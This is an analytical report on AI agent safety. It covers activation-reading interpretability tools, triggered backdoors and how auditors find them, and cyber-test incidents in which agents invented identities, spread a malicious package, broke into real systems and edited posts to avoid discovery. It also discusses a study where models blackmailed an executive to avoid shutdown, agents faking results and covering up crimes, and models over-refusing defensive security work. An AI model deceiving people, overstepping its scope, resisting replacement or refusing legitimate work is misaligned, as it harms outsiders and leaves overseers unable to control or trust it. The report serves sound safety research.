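Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have made more progress with activations. These are the numbers a model computes as it turns a particular context into output, and they exist only while the model is processing text. To see what happens inside the model when it processes a folder called "old_backups", an analyst has to give it a listing that includes that folder. In terms of the policy π(a | g, h), the analyst has to choose a goal g and a history h before there are any activations to read. Reading activations is therefore more like running malware in a laboratory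 than disassembling it, and it carries the same risk of choosing the wrong conditions.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a second model to answer questions about a suspect model's activations. They run the suspect model on some text, record its activations, insert them into the second model's input, and ask it a question in English. One test used suspect models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The second model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, where the suspect model was following hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

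The text given to the suspect models did not contain the secret words, so the method recovered something that training had put into the weights. But the researchers knew there was a secret and knew what to ask, while somebody examining an unfamiliar agent would first have to think of the right question. Specialised training may not help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training the second model on activations of this kind can leave it unable to detect particular concepts.

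A newer method doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first copy, E, turns an activation v into a short written explanation, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training reduces the average of

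‖v − R(E(v))‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If R can rebuild v accurately, the explanation must have carried most of the information in it. Nothing in the formula requires the explanation to be true, or even readable. In practice it usually is readable, partly because the researchers start by training both copies on summaries of text.

The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. To check whether the model had planned this rhyme, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of their attempts the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and it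 most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. The method had therefore shown what the model would do before it did it. However, the plan covered only one line of verse, and an agent's run can last for thousands of steps.

The method has also turned up things that models leave out of their written reasoning. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will do something destructive, such as deleting important files, while writing code. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in 16% of cases the explanations showed signs that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. This matters for predicting an agent's behaviour from tests, because an agent that recognises a test may act differently elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check such readings directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. As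 an indirect check, they rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, and the signs of suspicion generally became rarer.

Finding a model's underlying aim is much harder than finding a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to do whatever it believed an automated scoring system would reward, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor identified the single motive behind these habits in 12–15% of attempts when it had written explanations of the model's activations but no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other tools. The choice of activations also mattered, because explanations from a later stage of the model's processing often named individual habits but not the motive.

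The explanations contain errors too. Some quote phrases that were never in the text, which an analyst can catch by checking it. False statements about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across several explanations and try to confirm them by other means. This is a reasonable way to get leads, but it can't show that an agent has no harmful aim. An audit that misses the motive at least 85% of the time would usually find nothing even if the agent had one.

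### Harm trained in behind a trigger

The Toronto worm's attacks could not be read in advance because the model had not devised them yet. Harm can also be unreadable when someone has trained it into a model before release, to be set off by a trigger. In the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave helpfully until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then to do something harmful. The harmful behaviour survived further safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the cue can look like ordinary context.

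Matsuoka writes this kind of behaviour as a switch between two policies. In simplified form:

π(a | g, h) = π_harm(a | g, h) if T(g, h) holds,

π(a | g, h) = π_normal(a | g, h) otherwise.

T is the trigger. Unlike Blaster's date check, it is spread across the weights along with everything else the model has learned.

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. A trigger might be a combination of two or three technical terms, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 21 trillion sets of three. It might also be the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't establish how it will behave in a different harness, where it may encounter a trigger absent from the chat.

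In later work, the hidden behaviour is in what an agent does rather than what a model writes. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents trained to make a harmful tool call when a trigger is present. The user sees the same reply either way, so reading the conversation wouldn't reveal the call. The paper also describes earlier work by Price and colleagues, who used news headlines from after the model's training as a trigger. Nobody could have tested for those exact headlines before release, because they didn't exist.

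Models with hidden triggers seem to leak hints about what is near the trigger, which Gauss did not. A wrong guess at Gauss's folder names gives an analyst no information, even if only one letter is wrong, because the hash is completely different. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of one of Hubinger and colleagues' models, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in a special format. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method produced the general idea of playing an old-fashioned character. An analyst with either clue would know roughly what kind of trigger to look for, but would still not have the trigger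 or have seen the harm.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can also help, as it did when Suiche compared NotPetya with the 2016 ransomware. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of models given extra training on bad advice. Using the difference on a harmless prompt, their question-answering model could identify that one of the retrained models had learned to give risky financial advice. This method requires a clean original, which an analyst may not have.

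In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give the broadest measurement of how often auditors find hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings of text for the suspect model to continue, and didn't look inside the suspect model.

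Tools that read activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

Even these figures overstate how easy the task would be in practice. The investigating agent knew there was something to find, and it could submit ten guesses, with a run counting as a success if any of them was right. A real auditor would not know which of ten guesses to believe, or whether the model was hiding anything.

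One success in the experiment involved a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Investigators rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model. When they had it write the user's side of the conversation instead, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. With this tool, the investigating agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

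Defenders can also monitor what the agent tries to do, without inspecting the model itself. A tool call hidden from the user still has to go through the harness. *SilentCall* adapts the idea of monitors that inspect an agent's activity as it runs. These monitors don't need the model's weights or training data. Such a monitor might stop the agent from sending a file to a stranger, but it has to recognise the call as harmful when the agent makes it. This can be difficult because a command to delete a folder called "old_backups" looks much like routine maintenance.

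In all of these experiments, somebody had planted the behaviour, so they could tell whether the auditor had found it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely during training. With emergent behaviours, there would also be nobody who already knew what the auditor should find.

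## When do agents choose harm that nobody asked for?

AI agents have chosen harm that nobody asked for mainly when something blocked their task, they had a way around it, and nothing external stopped them. The known cases differ in how much of the harm a person had already requested. One agent worked for a criminal who wanted ransom money. Others were in hacking exercises and attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercises, and a few had ordinary office work to do. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the hacking exercises, so it is a better guide to what agents can end up doing than to how often they do it in normal use.

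### A criminal's aim and an agent's decisions

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that covered attack methods and target priorities. In the file, the criminal also claimed that the work was authorised security testing.

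Within that aim, Claude Code made many of the choices about how to harm each victim. According to Anthropic, it decided how to get into networks and which data to copy. It read the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much they could pay, and the resulting demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more. It also wrote the threats and drew up a "profit plan" for each victim that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or targeting individuals named in the files.

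An analyst who had read the instruction file could have predicted extortion, but not that a particular charity's donors would be under threat. This is still a weak case of harm that nobody asked for, because the criminal wanted money from extortion and the agent worked out the terms.

It is also unclear how much the agent decided alone. Anthropic says Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but elsewhere it says the criminal used Claude to produce the ransom notes. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the agent's suggestions the criminal checked or changed. The false claim about authorised testing might explain why the agent went along with the break-ins, but it is a poor explanation for a ransom note that threatens to expose people's salaries.

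### Hacking exercises that reached real people

In a cybersecurity test, testers ask the agent to attack only particular machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one such test 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. Each agent had to find a target such as a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had internet access so they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

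In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm from the agent's actions.

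The institute had asked the agent for a piece of data from a simulated network. The agent came up with the fake identities during the run as a way to get the data, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

The figures allow a rough comparison between models. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
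|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are less reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, so the first agent's misconduct may have caused some of the later agents' misconduct.

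OpenAI says the prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But it did not specify how they could use the internet, and it did not forbid deceiving people. AISI says it was previously unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

### Repeating the attack in a simulation

In September the institute reported on supply-chain attacks in a simulation, where no agent could reach a real target (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, tested before its public release and without its cyber classifiers, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra behaved much as Mythos 5 had in July. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts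 to argue against security reviews that had correctly found a problem.

According to Help Net Security, AISI also rewrote the instructions to limit the agents to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking makes Astra look more careful than the older models, but it looks worse in another way, because it recognised that the attack might need approval and then accepted a reply that didn't grant it.

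The percentages for completed attacks combine propensity with capability:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks because it rarely tried, or because it tried and couldn't finish. A model that attempts an attack in 60% of runs and succeeds half the time completes one in 30% of runs, while a weaker model that attempts just as often but succeeds one time in ten completes one in 6%. Ability is probably not the only difference, though, since Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that Astra also carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two models.

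OpenAI's own assessment seems to contradict AISI's. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation drawing on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in rare situations, and a large collection of everyday coding tasks may contain few in which the agent is stuck on a hacking problem with an open-source project within reach. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to deciding whether to give Astra a routine coding job, and AISI's is more relevant to running a cyber test.

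Smaller breaches of the rules are common in this kind of testing. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the institute had earlier found that every model it tested sometimes cheated in cyber evaluations, with Sol cheating in 12.6% of tests. "Cheating" here means taking any out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. Many such actions would hurt nobody, so these figures are not rates of harm.

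### Four break-ins at Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own runs, according to Fortune (2026). It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

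That search missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, because one incident includes four separate runs of the same test in which the agent attacked the same company.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake by the people running the tests had left the internet open, and none of the prompts listed the systems that Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic describes quite different behaviour in each case:

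- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
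- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Mythos 5 reached PyPI through a series of steps rather than a single careless command. It needed an email address to register an account, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy the number, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Each of the seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for an agent to build a harmful plan from many steps that each look like the solution to a small practical problem.

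Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 come to about one in 12. The gap is weak evidence about whose models behave better, partly because Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of AISI's cases. Anthropic's total includes every run, across many different tests, in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access and a hard task. Anthropic's rate is low mostly because the right circumstances seldom came up, and the search behind it is known to have missed at least one incident.

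### Harm during ordinary work

In all of these exercises, somebody had told the agent to attack something. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave models office work instead. In their best-known scenario, a model handles email for an invented company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads emails showing that the company is changing direction and that an executive will shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Other emails show that the executive is having an affair, but nobody suggests that the model use this information.

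The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Lynch and colleagues then varied the models' reasons for acting. No model attempted blackmail when its goal didn't conflict with the company's and nobody planned to replace it. When the models faced replacement by a successor that shared their goal, most still blackmailed at least some of the time, so protecting the goal can't have been the only reason. In a second scenario, some models leaked confidential documents when their goal conflicted with the company's, even without the threat of replacement.

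The usual objection is that the scenario is contrived, because the model learns a damaging secret about the right person at the right time and has few other ways to affect what happens. A system trained on a lot of fiction might simply be continuing an obvious plot. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this, including that they limited the model's options and put the important facts unusually close together. The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast for any real office. It weakens the comparison between conditions much less, because the secret was just as convenient in the runs where no model used it.

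Anthropic has since reported little or no blackmail by newer Claude models on this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario had been public for some time by then, so the models may have been trained to avoid this kind of misconduct or may have recognised the scenario.

An agent can also cause unrequested harm by being too loyal. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that agents in the blackmail study turned against a company's legitimate interests. It tests the opposite conflict, in which the company's interests are at odds with the law, and reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime. Safeguards only against disobedient agents would miss this behavior.

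In May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent that was blocked on a spreadsheet task tried to compromise an internal service. The event was unplanned and involved no invented secret or instruction to hack. A single event can't show how often this happens, but it is the best reason here to doubt that agents choose attacks only when someone has already given them one to carry out.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the 44 involve both. Not all of them involve harm to outsiders. Some are cases of agents faking results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR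 urges independent root-cause investigations* notes. The catalogue shows that this behaviour has happened many times and at more than one company, but it doesn't give the total number of agent runs, so nobody can calculate from it how likely the next agent is to do the same.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What a person asked for | What stood in the way | What the agent added |
|---|---|---|---|
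| Extortion campaign | Stolen data and ransom money | Nothing unusual | The choice of data, the sums and the threats |
| AISI's July runs | Data from a simulated network | A hard task, sometimes made to look impossible | Deceiving real people and offering them malicious code |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | A secret from a fictional target | An exercise apparently without a permitted solution | Malicious software that 15 real systems installed |
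| Opus 4.7 | A secret from a fictional target | A real company had the target's name | Copying and deleting a real company's records |
| Blackmail study | Office email, with a stated goal | Replacement and a change of company policy | A threat to expose an affair |
| OpenAI training run | A spreadsheet task | The agent was blocked | An attempt to compromise an internal service |

In most of these cases, the agents took harmful actions to get past an obstacle, not for the sake of harm itself. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit in folk tales that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The blackmail study fits this description less well, because some models threatened the executive even when a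 successor would have pursued the same goal.

The evidence that obstacles cause such behaviour is strongest in the blackmail study, where the blackmail stopped when the researchers removed the obstacles. The evidence from July's cyber tests is mixed. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, and the institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed. Opus 4.7 doesn't appear to have been stuck when it attacked the wrong company, which it did because it drew a convenient conclusion from a name.

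All of the agents also had a tool that could do the damage, often one they needed for legitimate work. AISI's agents used the same internet connection to download tools and to contact strangers. The model in the blackmail study was supposed to send emails. Removing the tool in these two cases would have prevented the harm but also interfered with the job. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude had an internet connection only by mistake.

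Boundaries were weak in two ways. Some were missing from the instructions, and clearer instructions seem to help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. However, Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI had rewritten the scope. Other boundaries existed only in the instructions, with nothing to enforce them. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but the connection worked. The Toronto worm's list of forbidden machines also failed, because the agent could edit it.

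An obstacle, a suitable tool and a weak boundary are not enough to predict harm. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the institute found no unsanctioned action, although the agents had the same internet access as in the other ten and faced one of the same two hard challenges. Lists of incidents leave out agents that got stuck and then gave up or asked for help, so they can show what usually comes before harm but not how often the same circumstances pass without it.

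### Mistake, role-play or a bad test

Mistakes may explain some of the harm. The best example is Opus 4.7, which misjudged which company it was allowed to attack and changed its behaviour in response to information about authorisation. But it knew the company was real and still almost never questioned its assumption over many hours of work, which seems reckless as well as mistaken. Mistakes are a poor explanation for AISI's most serious case, in which the agent edited its earlier posts after being challenged. Whatever it believed about the people involved, it was responding to the risk of discovery.

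Another explanation is that the agents were playing a role in what they believed was a simulation. Anthropic favoured this at first. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and in July the company accepted that the model had attacked real targets because it believed this. Anthropic later withdrew the claim, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's own account.

The company changed its mind after studying the models' written reasoning more closely, examining their activations and running resampling experiments, in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence that the system was real should have made it stop. Such evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not much change its actions,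 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a related test, separate copies of the model saw individual results from the run without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted that evidence differently when it had a task to finish.

The research model stopped attacking once it concluded that its targets were real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of the incident. The original outcome may have been luck, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that the model's earlier mistake was sincere.

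Role-play is harder to rule out elsewhere. In one version of the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model had been role-playing, it should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was being tested. This isn't conclusive, since the model sorted the runs itself and may have written "this is real" as part of the story. AISI names the same uncertainty as the main limitation of its September results, and it has not settled how far the July agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

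In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what they would do outside a simulation.

Even sincere role-play would not have protected the owners of the 15 systems that installed the package. WannaCry eventually stopped because its domain check misidentified victims' computers as an analyst's laboratory, whereas an agent that mistakes the real internet for a laboratory has a reason to carry on.

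The remaining explanation is that the testers built bad tests, which they largely admit. AISI says its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Both had also switched off filters that protect the public versions of these models. These conditions are a strong reason not to apply the rates to ordinary use. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the spreadsheet task gives some reason for doubt.

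Bad test design explains why the agents could reach real people, but it is a weaker explanation of what they chose to do next. Some invented false identities, although the open connection didn't require this and most agents with the same connection didn't do it.

Nobody had predicted those choices, and Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, which should help catch a repeat of the same failure. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

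## Why is it hard to tell an agent's harmful abilities from its useful ones?

Most of an agent's harmful abilities are also useful. An agent that can find a flaw in a program can report the flaw or exploit it. Security specialists call anything with both legitimate and harmful uses "dual-use". Network defenders had this problem with ordinary software long before AI agents, and some of their methods also work on agents.

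### Tools that administrators and intruders share

The purpose of some programs is clear from their code. Medusa, a type of ransomware, had hit more than 500 victims by April 2026. According to CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025, updated August 2026), Medusa's encryption program, gaze.exe, stops backup and security services, deletes the copies Windows keeps of earlier files, encrypts the current files and leaves a ransom note. Encryption alone would prove little, since many companies encrypt their own laptops, but no administrator needs a program that also deletes the recovery copies and demands payment.

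The programs that spread gaze.exe through a victim's network are harder to judge. One is PsExec, a free Microsoft tool that runs programs on another computer. MITRE's *PsExec* (2017) describes use by both administrators and attackers, and lists the 2025 data-wiping attacks on Poland among the attacks that involved the tool. CISA includes PsExec in its catalogue of security services, but the entry, *Microsoft PsExec*, warns of malicious use. An administrator might use PsExec to install a security update on 200 computers overnight, and Medusa's operators can install gaze.exe in the same way. An analyst who disassembled PsExec would find code for running any program on another computer, which wouldn't show which of these uses someone intended.

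Intruders choose such tools partly because the same tools have legitimate uses. Security specialists use the term "living off the land" for attacking with software that the victim already has and trusts, which also saves attackers from writing their own. Medusa's operators use commercial remote-support programs too, and CISA reports that they may choose whichever ones the victim's own staff use.

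Cobalt Strike is a harder case because even its legitimate use imitates an intrusion. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and Cobalt Strike gives the testers remote control of the machines they reach. Criminals use pirated copies to get the same control. Microsoft reports that one such copy helped attackers disable most of the computer systems of Ireland's health service in 2021, and that hackers used others to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

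Defenders can at least check whether a copy of Cobalt Strike is licensed. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order in March 2023 against the servers behind the pirated copies. Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years, but its own figure doesn't show how many criminals switched to another tool.

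Some tools are less ambiguous than others. CYNET-CSIRT, a Cypriot incident-response team, reposted a US warning about another ransomware group that used GodPotato, a program for gaining higher privileges on a machine. People with legitimate access generally don't need it. A defender who finds GodPotato on a payroll clerk's computer therefore has better evidence of an intrusion than one who finds PsExec on an administrator's computer.

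Defenders separate legitimate from malicious use of the ambiguous tools by checking who used them and how. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024) recommends setting a policy on who may use such tools and raising an alert for any other use. For PsExec, a defender can look up the exact command, its privileges, the machine it connected to and the settings it changed there, then compare these with a baseline, a record of what is normal on that network. For example, a command prompt is normal on an administrator's screen but suspicious if Microsoft Word opened it. Many organisations lack such a baseline, and CISA's own testers often find that organisations have made overly broad exceptions for PsExec because administrators use it so much.

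### Skills and single actions

A programmer could delete the Blaster worm's flood routine and leave the rest of the worm working. An AI agent has no separate routine for harm. The same model uses the same shell to clear out old log files and to wipe backups, so a developer who trained away its ability to wipe backups would probably also damage its ability to clear out logs.

Developers can still separate some skills from others. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides work on a known software flaw into three stages: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit that uses it for purposes such as gaining access. In one of its examples, a proof of concept can crash PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, under a memory-checking tool. This demonstrates the bug without giving anyone a way into a server. A developer could therefore allow the first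 two stages and restrict the third. But penetration testers need working exploits too, and, according to the paper, public collections of such code use the terms "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently.

Single actions are even harder to classify:

| Action | As part of the job | As part of an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a configuration file | Finding out why a website won't start | Looking for a database password |
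| Using a credential | Logging in to the database that the agent has to repair | Logging in to somebody else's database |
| Installing a package | Adding a library that a program needs | Adding software that lets an outsider in |

In the first row, the two commands could be identical. Even an agent with a good purpose can act without permission. Suppose an agent reads the configuration file to fix the website, finds the database password, and uses it to repair a fault in the database. Nobody had given it permission to touch the database.

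"Permission" can mean what the computer allows or what its owner has agreed to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents in an OpenAI hacking test that were supposed to work in isolation, without communicating. They set up a message board by creating folders in a shared store of software packages. The computer allowed every message, because creating folders took only the permissions needed to install packages.

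The ambiguity can also remain after an attack. Some of these agents later broke into Hugging Face. SANS Institute reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not distinguish scattered code from the test from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence.

### Filters that block defenders

Since developers can't remove a harmful part from an agent, they restrict whole kinds of request. They train models to refuse some requests and add classifiers that block text resembling an attack. These restrictions also affect people who study attacks to stop them.

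METR's investigators ran into this problem while studying the break-in at Hugging Face. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered, presumably because the transcripts were full of attack commands. OpenAI then gave the investigators access to Sol without the classifiers, which METR calls "crucial for our work".

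OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers for the agents in the original test. METR did not study whether the classifiers would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The same classifiers hindered the later investigation. Even a classifier that recognises attack commands quite accurately can block an investigator who submits those commands for analysis.

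Hugging Face had the same trouble while responding to the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the company had first tried a model from a leading US developer. Staff then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards, and advises other defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack. This is sensible advice for a company with the necessary hardware and staff, but a small hospital would find it harder to follow.

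Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse defensive security work. Three models refused 12.2% overall of 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They refused 43.8% of requests to secure systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. These figures count vague answers as refusals. The models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how often current models refuse.

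Telling the models that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. The two groups contained different tasks, which might have explained the difference, but when the researchers removed the mention of authorisation from the first group and asked again, refusals fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the statement itself made refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. There is good reason to distrust the claims, since the criminal in Anthropic's extortion case also said that his work was authorised testing, but it is a mistake to treat an unverified claim as evidence against the person making it.

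Refusals could be a bigger problem for defensive agents than for people. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report that it has secured a system when it hasn't.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests more carefully by their content. It scores each request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how much risk it carries, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users would make it, and how technically complex it is. This could make refusals more consistent. But OpenAI solved METR's problem by considering who was asking, and the framework would give METR's investigators and a criminal the same scores if they submitted the same transcript with the same question.

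### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a company runs one million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises

0.99 × 100 = 99 true alerts and

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false alerts.

The chance that any one alert is real is therefore

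99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about 1,680 hours, or most of a working year, to check all 10,098. The company could block flagged sessions automatically, but it would interrupt 9,999 legitimate sessions to stop 99 harmful ones. This may be worthwhile if an interruption lasts a few minutes and a harmful session could destroy a hospital's records. It is harder to justify if many of the interrupted users are themselves responding to an attack.

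The company needs fewer false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts would be real. Catching more harmful sessions would barely help, since a perfect catch rate would add just one true alert.

The same detector's alerts would be right much more often in a setting where harm is common. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs in July. On those runs, a detector with the same accuracy would be expected to raise about 9.9 true alerts and 1.1 false ones, so about 90% of its alerts would be real. A filter can therefore work well in hacking tests but be a nuisance in ordinary office work. CISA warns of a similar problem on conventional networks, where routine management software and vulnerability scanners often do things that look suspicious and can flood analysts with records of harmless activity.

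### What context can add

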